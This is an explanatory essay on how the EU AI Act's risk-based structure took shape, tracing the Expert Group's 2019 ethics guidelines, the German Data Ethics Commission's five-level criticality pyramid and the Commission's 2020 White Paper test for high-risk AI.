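# How the EU AI Act's Risk Tiers Took Shape, 2018–2021: The Expert Group's Guidelines, the German Criticality Pyramid and the 2020 White Paper

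## What did the EU's expert group settle in 2019, before there were risk tiers?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put it forward in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it three years later. It follows a risk-based approach, in which legal duties get stricter as the harm a system could cause becomes more serious or more likely.

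Most accounts of the Act describe four levels of risk. The highest covers prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then penalises them in an unrelated part of life. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, come next, and their makers must meet a long list of requirements before selling them. The third level carries only transparency duties. For example, a company offering a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, has almost no new obligations. General-purpose models have separate rules outside the four levels. Under the Act as adopted, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules to 2 December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems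 such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The Commission had no risk tiers in 2018. In its AI strategy that April, it promised investment, preparation for economic and social change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. It began work on the framework in June by setting up an advisory body, the High-Level Expert Group on AI (the Expert Group), with 52 members from 28 countries. It asked the group to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and national governments.

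The fullest account comes from the group's coordinator at the Commission, the lawyer Nathalie Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She defends the result but openly acknowledges the strain. The experts had six months for a first draft and three more for a final version. Their mandate was to write non-binding guidelines. Under their rules of procedure, they were to adopt documents by consensus, and any member could attach a dissenting opinion, though nobody did.

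The membership of the 52-person group was also disputed. At the European Parliament in March 2019, one member, the Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), showed a slide that divided the group into 23 people from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted lobby associations with the companies, which brought that total to 26, half the group. They counted four experts in ethics.

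The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December 2018, and more than 500 commenters responded during the six-week public consultation. The group presented the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019, and the Commission published a communication supporting them the same day. The Commission runs about 700 expert groups and, as Smuha notes, rarely devotes a communication to a document written by one of them.

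### From three components to a checklist

The Guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete, starting with the idea of trustworthy AI, which has three components. AI should be lawful (it complies with existing law), ethical (it respects values that the law may not yet reflect) and robust (it does not cause harm by accident). The draft had only two components because it combined legal compliance and ethics into a single "ethical purpose". Commenters complained that this blurred the line between what companies must do and what they ought to do. The group had a small legal task force separate law from ethics, and "lawful" became its own component. The Guidelines give guidance only on ethics and robustness.

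The guidelines then set out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out how and why a system reached its result. The experts' December draft had listed five principles and credited them to AI4People, a project whose published framework has the philosopher Luciano Floridi as first author. AI4People had taken four of them from medical ethics and added explicability. In the final text the group dropped beneficence, the duty to do good, which Smuha counts among the points that divided members most.

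From the principles the experts derived requirements, ten in the draft and seven in the final version. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a short official summary, explains what each one asks:

1. Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed decisions, and someone should be in a position to supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system should be secure, accurate and reproducible in its results, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
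3. Privacy and data governance: those in charge should protect personal data, look after the quality of the data and control who has access to it.
4. Transparency: others should be able to trace and understand a decision, and people should know when they are interacting with AI.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities and involve those whom the system affects.
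6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers should consider the effects on society, on other living beings and on future generations.
7. Accountability: someone should answer for the outcome, auditors should be able to examine the system, and people it has harmed should have a way to seek redress.

The document ends with an assessment list that turns each requirement into questions developers can ask about their own projects, some as specific as whether they have counteracted the risk of job losses.

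### One standard for all AI

In this structure, all seven requirements apply to a system whatever its level of risk, whether it recommends music or helps doctors choose a treatment. Smuha describes the outcome as a horizontal framework "applicable to all AI systems", and says the members reached consensus on this and agreed that its implementation would have to vary with context.

The Guidelines treated risk only as a matter of degree within a requirement. The experts asked for safety measures in proportion to the size of the risk, and for explanations above all where a system has a significant impact on people's lives. Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019), in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a brief for the German think tank cep, approved of this proportionality because a music service should not have to meet the same standard as an AI-controlled nuclear reactor. But they objected that the Guidelines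 set no standard at all. Each company judges the risk of its own product, and so has a reason to judge it low. A public list of risk classes would be one way to take that judgement away from companies, but Gasparotti and Hoffmann did not propose one. They asked for more examples and for sector-specific guidance.

Two passages in the draft could be mistaken for the origin of the risk tiers, but neither sorts AI applications for legal purposes. A footnote describes five levels of autonomy, from a program that only reacts to stimuli to a machine that must understand the rules and conventions of the world around it. The experts wrote that more autonomy calls for more testing and stricter governance, but they attached no set of duties to any of the five levels. The other passage mentions a "risk-assessment approach" in a discussion of artificial consciousness and self-improving general AI, where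 the probability of harm seemed very low and the possible harm very high.

The assessment list was piloted from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The experts had wanted to test it on a few use cases before publishing anything, but they ran out of time and persuaded the Commission to run a pilot afterwards, with a survey, interviews and an online forum. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 reports that more than 350 organisations took part. The main finding, according to the White Paper, was that existing law already reflected a number of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. Because the Guidelines were voluntary, they might not fill that gap. The Commission drew on them when it outlined six legal requirements for high-risk AI in the same White Paper. The Expert Group issued a revised checklist for self-assessment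 in July 2020.

### The red lines

Metzinger's original task in the group was to list what nobody in Europe should do with AI. By Klöver and Fanta's account, he and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer at the online retailer Zalando, held several workshops and drew up a list that included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face and AI systems that don't disclose that they are AI. Industry members then pressed to remove the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable", and neither appears in the final Guidelines. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, said the push came mainly from Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

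The December draft already treats Metzinger's subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", so the milder heading was in place before the public saw anything. Under that heading, the draft first acknowledges that members could not agree how far the areas, as worded, raised concerns. The final version, in April, softened the treatment further by moving the concerns from the first chapter, where they sat beside the principles they might violate, to a closing section of examples, next to the opportunities that AI offers.

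The final Guidelines also dropped the draft's sentence "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", a change that matters more than the move. They keep a weaker passage, which accepts scoring where there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair. The draft was already inconsistent, however. Five pages after that sentence, it objected to large-scale moral scoring by public authorities "especially" when disproportionate or without a legitimate purpose, and asked for an opt-out from more limited kinds of scoring.

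Metzinger's conclusion that the document no longer held any non-negotiable principle goes too far if taken literally. The final text describes certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. It also tells developers not to proceed with a system in a given form if they can't find an ethically acceptable trade-off, and Metzinger acknowledges in his own slides that such situations can arise. But red lines were meant to name specific applications, and the passage doesn't name any.

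Metzinger's wider charge was "ethics washing", which he defined as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In an April 2019 op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the Guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" and, in the same sentence, the best in the world on the subject. The timetable lends the charge some support. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the Guidelines, an interruption that suited companies that did not want binding rules soon.

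Smuha replies that the Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines, and that no expert group can make law anyway, so critics who wanted law should have taken their complaint elsewhere. She points out that plenty of EU law already applied to AI and that nobody had put new legislation on hold. She adds that the consensus rule prevented any one camp from imposing its views. That last argument seems weak on red lines, because a consensus rule also lets one determined camp keep a phrase out, which is what Metzinger and Pachl say happened.

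Her remark that the most controversial questions often did not split the group by type of employer is better supported. Her examples are beneficence and artificial general intelligence, which members argued over until the last hour of their last meeting. Klöver and Fanta's reporting supports her remark. The members who threatened to leave over the long-term risks were two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Floridi, whose framework had supplied the draft's principles. The journalists write that only a footnote on those risks survived, but the final Guidelines also keep a short paragraph. Industry pressure is a good explanation for the missing red lines, but not for the other things Metzinger disliked.

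### What the group told lawmakers in June

The group's second document is the best evidence that the debate was not staged purely to delay legislation. The Policy and Investment Recommendations appeared on 26 June 2019, less than three months after the Guidelines, and Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting them. Smuha reports that in them the experts asked the EU to explore binding regulation for the critical concerns. They also asked it to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and oversight before deployment for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

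The group also took up risk-based regulation here. It wrote that the character, intensity and timing of regulation should depend on the type of risk a system creates. Lawmakers should distinguish several classes of risk and respond more strongly as the probability or impact of harm rises. The group recommended a precautionary approach to applications that posed an "unacceptable" risk, and called for a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. It had dropped this prohibition from its advice to companies in April, but restored it two months later in its advice to governments. The Commission's 2021 proposal included a ban on social scoring by public authorities.

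This is much closer to the AI Act than anything in the Guidelines, but it is still less specific than the Act. The experts did not say how many classes there should be, so a lawmaker could follow the passage and create two levels or five. They also gave no test for deciding which class a system belongs in.

Michael Veale (2020), of the law faculty at University College London, thought the document had significant deficits. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, he criticised how the group framed the problem, whose expertise it represented, and its failure to acknowledge the power and infrastructure on which the modern information economy rests. Two facts partly answer the complaint about representation. The Commission chose members from consumer bodies, trade unions and other non-governmental organisations as well as companies, and a consumer advocate and a technology lobbyist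 shared the drafting. Pachl herself was not satisfied with that balance. The complaint about power is harder to answer, although one could argue that a report on AI need not also cover market structure. The group had just recommended a scheme that grades applications one at a time, which will tend to miss whatever a firm can do because it controls the infrastructure beneath them all.

The Act refers to the Guidelines by name in Recital 27, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and create no duties of their own. The recital first presents the risk-based approach as the basis for binding rules, then recalls the group's 2019 work. It lists the seven requirements as non-binding "principles", a word the experts had reserved for their four. Under the recital, designers of AI models should apply the seven where possible and use them as a basis for voluntary codes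 of conduct. The recital attributes the seven requirements to the Expert Group, but not the levels of risk. Other parts of the Act turn several of the requirements, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency, into legal obligations for high-risk systems, but for the spam filter they remain advice.

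## How did Germany's Data Ethics Commission sort systems into five levels?

On 23 October 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission presented an Opinion containing 75 recommendations. The Opinion proposed five classes of risk and listed factors for choosing between them. Four months earlier, the Expert Group had recommended classes of risk without specifying them. The German federal government had set up the Commission on 18 July 2018 and given it a year to answer a set of questions about algorithmic decisions, AI and data. The lawyer Christiane Wendehorst and the medical ethicist Christiane Woopen co-chaired it.

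Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, was one of the 16 members. In *Alle meine Daten*, a speech he gave twelve days after the handover, Kelber (2019) said the government's questions would have supplied work for five to ten years. Another member, the computer scientist Marit Hansen, wrote in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), an article for the journal FIfF-Kommunikation, that few members had solid training in ethics, despite the commission's name, and that lawyers outnumbered members from any other discipline. Three seats belonged to institutions: Kelber's office, the consumer federation vzbv and the industry federation BDI. The members, including the BDI, adopted the recommendations by consensus.

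### Why the members did not stop at AI

The Data Ethics Commission regarded AI as only one kind of algorithmic system and wrote its rules for algorithmic systems in general. Kelber's reason was that conventional algorithms raise the same ethical questions. A lender can reject people unfairly with a short formula as easily as with a neural network, and the difference matters little to the rejected applicant. The broad scope also spared the members an argument about what counts as AI. But it brought almost all software within reach of the scheme, so the commission needed a way to leave most of it alone.

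The members also distinguished three kinds of decision by how much a machine contributes:

- An algorithm-based decision is a human decision that rests wholly or partly on information an algorithm has calculated. A doctor who reads a computed risk score and then makes up her own mind is an example.
- An algorithm-driven decision is still formally human, but the system's output narrows the person's real freedom to decide. The doctor may have two minutes per patient and have to justify every departure from the score.
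- An algorithm-determined decision takes effect automatically, and no human decides the individual case.

The members drew these distinctions because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts only decisions that rest solely on automated processing. They thought a system that merely informs or steers a human could have almost as much influence in practice as one that decides alone, so they wanted additional protection for people affected by the first two kinds of decision. They also wanted to replace Article 22's prohibition with more flexible rules that vary with risk.

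### How to measure criticality

The Data Ethics Commission said the law should treat systems more strictly the greater their potential for harm, which it called criticality. Criticality depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be.

Severity depends on the importance of the rights and interests at stake, such as life and physical integrity, privacy, or protection from discrimination. It also depends on how badly each person could suffer, how many people the system affects and how large the total damage could be, including losses that are hard to express in money. The commission listed harm to society separately because it may far exceed the total harm to individuals. For example, a system that slightly misleads a million voters might do considerable damage to an election while barely harming any one voter.

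To judge the likelihood of harm, the commission considered the algorithm's role in the decision, the decision's complexity, its effects and whether anyone can reverse them. The last two factors seem out of place, since an effect that nobody can undo makes harm worse rather than more likely. The grouping makes more sense if a mistake only counts as harm once it is too late to correct.

The commission also wrote that the likelihood and severity of harm may depend on whether the state or a private company runs the system and, for a company, on its market power. This is probably because people can't always go elsewhere. A shop's customers can try a competitor, but nobody can choose a different tax office, and a dominant firm's customers have few alternatives. The same software could therefore rank higher when a public authority or a dominant firm runs it.

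For the same reason, the members wanted the assessment to cover the whole sociotechnical system and not just the code. That system includes the software, its training data, the people involved and the setting in which they use it. In FIfF-Kommunikation, Hansen gives the example of a spam filter. Many people don't understand how their filter works, but they can use it safely if it moves suspicious messages to a folder that someone checks regularly. If the filter deleted the messages instead, the potential for harm would be greater, even with the same algorithm.

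### The five levels

The Data Ethics Commission drew the levels as a pyramid, with harmless applications at the base. The measures accumulate up to Level 4, and Level 5 replaces them with a ban. The examples in the table come from accounts of the Opinion by Kelber and Hansen.

| Level | Potential for harm | Legal measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures, only the general quality rules for products | Drinks machine, monitored spam filter |
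| 2 | Some | Operators publish a risk assessment and label the system; supervisors can demand information and carry out checks afterwards | Dynamic pricing without personalisation |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, licensing before use may be justified | Personalised prices |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, stricter transparency and possibly a live interface for constant supervision | Credit scoring by firms with massive market power |
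| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban | Autonomous weapons that kill without a human decision |

The published risk assessment at Level 2 should cover discrimination and risks to self-determination, privacy, bodily integrity and property, and explain how the operator measures the system's errors, both overall and for particular groups. At Level 4 the operator might also have to publish the factors in the calculation and their relative weights, the data, and the decision-making model. A supervisory authority could use the live interface to monitor the system while it runs.

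A pricing system can move up the pyramid with little change to its software. If an online shop raises the price of umbrellas for every customer whenever it rains, its dynamic pricing sits at Level 2. If the shop begins to use what it knows about each customer to estimate what that customer would pay, its pricing becomes personalised and moves to Level 3. Privacy is then at stake, and the shop may end up charging some groups more than others.

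Adding market power moves the example to Level 4. Hansen's (2021) slides, *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, summed up the three middle levels as a progression from dynamic pricing to personalisation to market power. Kelber's version switches at the last step from prices to credit scores calculated by a firm with massive market power. Both versions seem to follow the same logic, that a bad price or score does more damage when one firm's judgement is hard to avoid.

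The example at the top is less useful for deciding where a ban should begin. Kelber distinguished weapons that themselves determine a killing from software that only helps a soldier recognise objects, which applies the earlier distinction between kinds of decision to war. But most people would see that autonomous killing is at the dangerous end without a five-level scheme, and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The closest match to the Act's bans is in the other half of the Opinion, on data, where the Data Ethics Commission called for measures against ethically indefensible uses of data, including total surveillance and the deliberate exploitation of people's vulnerabilities.

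At every level, operators must label a system if people might mistake it for a human in an ethically problematic way. The AI Act has a similar rule for chatbots.

### What the scheme left open

The Data Ethics Commission called its five levels a "useful first stage", and it used only adjectives to distinguish them. Nobody could tell from "some", "significant" and "serious" alone how many wrongly refused loans separate one level from the next. "Regular or significant" at Level 3 is even harder to apply, because "regular" suggests frequency and "significant" suggests size. The commission also gave no formula for combining likelihood with severity, so it is unclear whether a very small chance of a disaster should rank above a daily nuisance.

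The Commission did not settle who would classify a system. It asked the legislator to develop a single assessment scheme with criteria that apply to every system, but companies could apply those criteria to their own products, an authority could do it for them, or the legislator could publish a list. Companies that classify their own systems have a reason to judge the risk low, an objection the think tank cep had already raised against the Expert Group's Guidelines. The duty to publish a risk assessment, which starts at Level 2, is also slightly circular, because an operator has to know something about the risk before knowing whether the duty applies.

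Hansen answers in FIfF-Kommunikation that the Opinion was never a draft law and that others would have to make it concrete. That is reasonable, since the Data Ethics Commission had one year and a very long list of questions. But the pyramid settled less than its neat shape suggests, and whoever wrote the law would still have to make the hardest choices.

### A European law on algorithmic systems

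Although it was advising the German government, the Data Ethics Commission wanted its scheme in EU law and proposed a Regulation on Algorithmic Systems (EU-ASR). This horizontal law would apply across all sectors and set general rules on which systems are permissible, how developers should design them, what operators must disclose, what rights affected people have and who supervises. Laws for individual sectors, at EU or national level, would add more specific rules, also based on criticality. Authorities that already knew a sector would do most of the supervising, with help from a new national centre of competence.

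The members thought data protection law was not enough, because an algorithmic system can injure people, cost them money or discriminate against them without processing any personal data. Kelber added that a single European regulation would give developers legal certainty and let them compete under the same rules, provided it also bound foreign companies that sell in the EU.

Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned the day after the report's publication that EU legislation modelled on the pyramid would be "a blueprint on what to do to fail in the digital economy" (Fortune, 2019). The European Commission's White Paper mentioned the pyramid in February 2020. According to vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021), a review of what had become of the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations, the German government took up part of the idea in its response to the White Paper, arguing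 for a somewhat finer-grained risk-based approach.

### Does a drinks machine need regulating?

The best-known objection came in April 2020 from Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry. In its *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, Bitkom praised many of the recommendations, especially on data, and agreed that risk depends on where and how people use an algorithm. But it argued that the commission had defined its risk-based approach in a way that defeats this principle, by treating algorithms as generally risky and attributing a potential for harm even to the one in a drinks machine. Bitkom warned that general regulation on that basis would produce bureaucracy that helps nobody and could undermine the government's strategy for promoting AI.

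The Data Ethics Commission used a drinks machine as an example of Level 1, the lowest level, to show what the law should leave alone. It defined this level as "zero or negligible potential for harm". Applications there need no special oversight and only have to meet the quality rules that apply to any product. In the drawing of the pyramid, a line above Level 1 marks where specific regulation begins. Kelber said in November 2019 that he was baffled by the charge of a "general suspicion" against algorithms, since the overwhelming majority would obviously belong to Level 1.

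He offered no count, though, and the worry about overregulation is stronger at Level 2, where the umbrellas would have given Bitkom a better example than the drinks machine. If "some" potential for harm is enough for Level 2, and a price that changes with demand already qualifies, then a petrol station that adjusts its prices by algorithm several times a day might have to publish a risk assessment. Whether that is excessive depends on how much the law would require of such an operator, and the members left this fairly open. They wrote that regulators should act at Level 2 as needed, and listed the instruments regulators might use. A critic could fairly ask for a higher threshold or a shorter list.

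### Similar colours, different content

After the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, Wendehorst, the former co-chair, compared it with the Opinion in a set of slides, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. She concluded that the proposal took many of the German points into account, and named the structure of the regulation, the broad notion of AI, the risk-based approach and the role of sectoral supervisors and data protection authorities. A paper from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme also describes criticality as the concept behind the EU proposal. These similarities don't show that the European Commission took the features from the Opinion, since the Expert Group had also recommended classes of risk, and a co-chair has an understandable interest in finding her own work in the result.

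Wendehorst warned that a similar pyramid "with similar colours" should not distract from the differences between the two schemes. One difference is how they classify systems. The Data Ethics Commission wanted a single set of criteria for every system, whereas the European Commission listed high-risk uses area by area. A list settles who classifies and lets a company check whether its system is covered, but it can leave out systems that do serious harm. The proposal listed credit scoring, for instance, but not personalised prices in shops, the Data Ethics Commission's example for Level 3.

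The two schemes also differ on outside checks. The Data Ethics Commission thought that licensing, or a preliminary check by a supervisory authority, would be useful at Levels 3 and 4. The proposal required a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which is a check before sale or use that a product meets the legal requirements. In most cases the company could do the assessment itself. Wendehorst noted that an outside body had to do it only for biometric systems under certain conditions, and where other laws, such as those on product safety, already required one. So a company could market a recruitment tool near the top of the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid without an outside check.

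She also found the proposal's idea of harm too narrow. Its bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities covered only physical or psychological harm, and she asked about economic decisions and voting. The ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities, and she asked about gatekeeper services, the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Market power was not a factor in the proposal, although it could move a system up the German pyramid.

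The people these systems assessed gained the least from the proposal's resemblance to the Data Ethics Commission's scheme. The proposal required providers to explain a high-risk system to the business using it, but not to the applicant or borrower it assessed, and Wendehorst found no individual rights or private enforcement in it. The Commission had recommended meaningful information for affected people and, in certain cases, an explanation of the individual decision. Parliament and the member states later moved some way towards these recommendations. The adopted Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, extends the ban on social scoring to companies, and allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions.

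## How did the 2020 White Paper decide which AI was high-risk?

As a candidate for President of the Commission in 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised to put forward legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office, which began on 1 December. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came out on 19 February, day 81 by the Commission's own count. It met the deadline but was not the promised legislation, since a White Paper sets out policy options and invites comments before anyone drafts a law. A week before its publication, Science|Business' *European Commission white paper will consider mandatory testing for ‘high-risk’ AI* had reported that binding rules were expected in the autumn. The Commission proposed them in April 2021.

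The Commission also feared for the single market. If each country wrote its own rules for AI, a company selling the same software across the EU might have to meet 27 different sets. As evidence, the Commission cited the five-level pyramid proposed by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, the prototype of a Danish data ethics seal and a voluntary certification system in Malta. It described the German scheme in one sentence, as a system running from no regulation for the most innocuous AI to a complete ban for the most dangerous, and did not return to it when it set out its own classes. The Commission therefore knew of the pyramid within four months of its publication, but used it as an example of how national rules could diverge if the EU did nothing, and did not adopt it.

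The White Paper's examples were weak evidence of that danger, though the worry may have been sound. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had itself asked for an EU regulation, the Maltese scheme was voluntary, and the Danish seal was only a prototype. The White Paper added that several member states were exploring national legislation, but it named no bills.

### The leaked draft

By then, journalists had been reporting on drafts for a month. Stolton, in *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, described a version with five options:

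1. a voluntary label for developers who meet requirements for ethical and trustworthy AI;
2. special rules for public authorities, similar to a Canadian directive, and for facial recognition;
3. binding requirements for high-risk applications only;
4. amendments to the EU's laws on safety and liability;
5. a system of public oversight that involves national authorities.

The draft favoured a combination of the last three options, but the headlines focused on a passage under the second. It raised the possibility of banning both companies and public authorities from using facial recognition in public spaces for three to five years, while experts worked out how to assess its effects. Gasparotti and Harta (2020), in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, an analysis for cep, add that the Commission would have considered exceptions for research and security. A broad security exception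 could have exempted the police, whose use of the technology worried many of its critics.

The draft also advised against the ban because such a far-reaching measure "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology", as quoted in Drozdiak's *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition* (2020). Officials preferred to rely on existing data protection law. By 21 January the Commission had dropped both the ban and the special rules for public authorities, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. Reuters reported the end of the proposed ban nine days later in *European Union drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas* (2020).

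Campaigners saw the Commission's decision to drop the idea of a blanket ban on facial recognition as a retreat. In The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, a Financial Times report, the researcher Stephanie Hare said she was appalled and that the Commission seemed to have got cold feet. A person familiar with the earlier draft said in the same report that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the proposal. Another source said the security community opposed a ban because it considered the technology a good tool. That opposition may well have mattered, but dropping an idea the Commission had both floated and argued against was less of a reversal than the headlines implied.

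The final White Paper kept the draft's method for identifying high-risk AI. Stolton wrote that an application had to meet one of two criteria, sector or use. Gasparotti and Harta report that it had to meet both, as the final text requires. The draft's examples of sectors were healthcare, transport, police and the judiciary, while the final version lists healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. According to a footnote, those parts could include asylum, migration, border controls, the judiciary, social security and employment services. The final version no longer names the police, but its wording could still cover them.

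### Two criteria and some exceptions

The Commission wanted to avoid a disproportionate burden, especially on small companies, so it proposed new duties for high-risk applications only. An application would normally count as high-risk if it met two criteria at once:

1. **Sector.** People use it in a sector where, given the activities typical of that sector, one can expect significant risks. The law would list the sectors "specifically and exhaustively", and legislators would review the list periodically.
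2. **Use.** Within that sector, people use it "in such a manner that significant risks are likely to arise".

For the second criterion, the European Commission suggested looking at the impact on the people and companies affected. It mentioned legal or similarly significant effects on their rights, a risk of injury, death or significant damage, and effects that people cannot reasonably avoid. The damage could be immaterial, which the draft's definition had not included. The wording on legal or similarly significant effects closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR. The inclusion of unavoidable effects resembles the Data Ethics Commission's concern with market power and with public authorities that nobody can avoid, but the White Paper gives no source for it, so the similarity may be coincidental.

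Some uses would be high-risk in every sector. The Commission's two examples were AI for recruitment and in situations that affect workers' rights, and AI for remote biometric identification and "other intrusive surveillance technologies". Remote biometric identification means identifying many people at a distance, continuously and in a public space, by checking their faces or other physical features against a database. An automated border gate does not do this, because it only confirms that a traveller is the person in the passport.

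The whole rule fits on one line:

high-risk = (listed sector AND risky use) OR exception

### Four cases

| Case | Listed sector? | Risky use? | Exception? | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment scheduling in a hospital | Yes | Normally not | No | Not high-risk | The Commission's own example |
| Diagnostic software in a hospital | Yes | Yes | No | High-risk | Inferred from the two criteria |
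| CV screening in a shop | Retail is not among the examples | Makes no difference | Yes, recruitment | High-risk | Stated for recruitment in any sector |
| Credit scoring in a bank | Finance is not among the examples | Probably | Not among the examples | Open | Inferred; the text does not settle it |

The hospital cases show why the Commission wanted a second criterion. Both systems are used in healthcare, but a missed tumour can kill a patient, while a double booking is only a nuisance. The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions for the scheduling software. If it also decided which patients could safely wait, an error could cause serious harm, and the use would probably be high-risk. EU law on medical devices already regulates much diagnostic software, and the Commission said existing law would continue to govern whatever it already covered.

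The shop's hiring software counts as high-risk only because of the exception. Without it, a supermarket could use an algorithm to reject thousands of applicants without meeting any of the new requirements, because selling groceries is not particularly dangerous.

Credit scoring is the hardest of the four to classify. A refused loan can change someone's life, so the use would probably meet the second criterion. But both criteria had to hold, and the Commission did not say whether finance would be on the list of sectors. One example suggests that it expected to cover credit. The section on human oversight, which deals only with high-risk AI, says that when a system rejects a credit card application, a human must be able to review the decision afterwards. The other examples there, social security benefits and driverless cars, both fall within sectors the Commission had named. But the section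 is about oversight, not about which uses are high-risk, so the example is weak evidence and a bank could not have relied on it. Legislators could have covered credit by adding finance to the list or by creating another exception, since the Commission was open to more exceptions for uses that affect consumer rights.

### What the list gained and what it missed

The exhaustive list had an advantage for companies. A firm outside the listed sectors would not have to argue about how dangerous its software was, and its competitors would be treated the same way. A list also partly answers cep's objection to letting companies judge their own risk, which Gasparotti and Harta had repeated about the leaked draft, because a hospital supplier cannot plausibly claim to work in retail. But the White Paper does not say who decides what "significant" means when judging how the AI is used.

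The drawback of this certainty was that harmful systems in unlisted sectors, such as personalised pricing in an online shop, would have fallen outside the high-risk category at least until the next review of the list. The boundaries between sectors would also have mattered. If the list included finance but not retail, a furniture shop that offered payment by instalments could have run the same scoring software as a bank and argued that it was not part of the financial sector.

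The exceptions close some of these gaps but restore some of the uncertainty about which AI is high-risk. The Commission offered them "as an illustration", so there could be others, whereas the list of sectors was exhaustive. A company in an unlisted sector therefore still had to ask whether its software affected workers' rights or counted as intrusive surveillance, and the White Paper does not define either. Software that assigns warehouse shifts, for example, could plausibly affect workers' rights.

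The exceptions also have no equivalent of the second criterion, because the uses they cover are "always" high-risk. Taken literally, this means the new requirements would not apply to a program that books patients' appointments but would apply to a similar program that books job interviews at the same hospital, because the latter is part of recruitment. The Commission probably did not intend this odd result, and a later draft could easily have fixed it.

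### From the label to the duties

The Commission proposed six kinds of requirement for high-risk AI and acknowledged the Expert Group's Guidelines as a source. It did not say which part of the Guidelines each requirement came from, so the matches in the table's last column are approximate.

| White Paper requirement | What it could involve | Closest of the Expert Group's seven |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data broad enough to prevent dangerous situations and representative enough to prevent discrimination; protection of privacy | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; privacy and data governance; technical robustness and safety |
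| Record-keeping | Records of the data and of how developers built and tested the system | Accountability; transparency |
| Information | A clear account of the system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy; telling people when they are dealing with AI | Transparency |
| Robustness and accuracy | Reproducible results, ways of coping with errors, resistance to attacks | Technical robustness and safety |
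| Human oversight | Review before or after a decision, a stop button, built-in limits | Human agency and oversight |
| Remote biometric identification | Specific safeguards, still to be decided | Privacy and data governance |

Record-keeping, information and human oversight correspond to the three gaps in existing law that came up in the pilot of the Expert Group's checklist. Of the group's seven requirements, only societal and environmental well-being has no counterpart in the White Paper's list. The European Commission moved it to another part of the paper and suggested there that the Coordinated Plan on AI, a programme of joint action with the member states, could address it. The sixth requirement on the White Paper's list, which covers remote biometric identification, had hardly any content yet. The section on it mostly restates data protection law, which allows such identification only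 where it is justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards.

A high-risk system would also need a conformity assessment before use. This could include testing, inspection or certification, and might cover the algorithm and the training data. Where EU product law already required an assessment, the AI checks would become part of it. A system that kept learning might need several assessments over its lifetime, and one that failed because of its data might need retraining in the EU. The Commission suggested that independent bodies designated by the member states could carry out the assessments. This arrangement is closer to the Data Ethics Commission's preliminary check than to the self-assessment in the 2021 proposal.

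For all other AI, the Commission suggested a voluntary label. A company could choose to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set written for the label, and advertise that it did. Once a company used the label, the requirements would bind it. In the leaked draft the label had been the first of several options, whereas in the final version it supplemented the binding rules. Gasparotti and Harta liked the idea because it left companies free to decide, but they pointed out that companies rarely used a similar certification scheme under the GDPR, which national authorities applied inconsistently.

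### Two classes and no bans

The White Paper therefore had only two classes, high-risk AI and everything else. Existing law would cover both, but a system just above the high-risk threshold would also face all the applicable new requirements, while one just below would face none of them. There was no intermediate class for systems that needed only transparency rules. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine was among the requirements for high-risk AI, so on a strict reading a shop would not have had to disclose that its chatbot was a machine.

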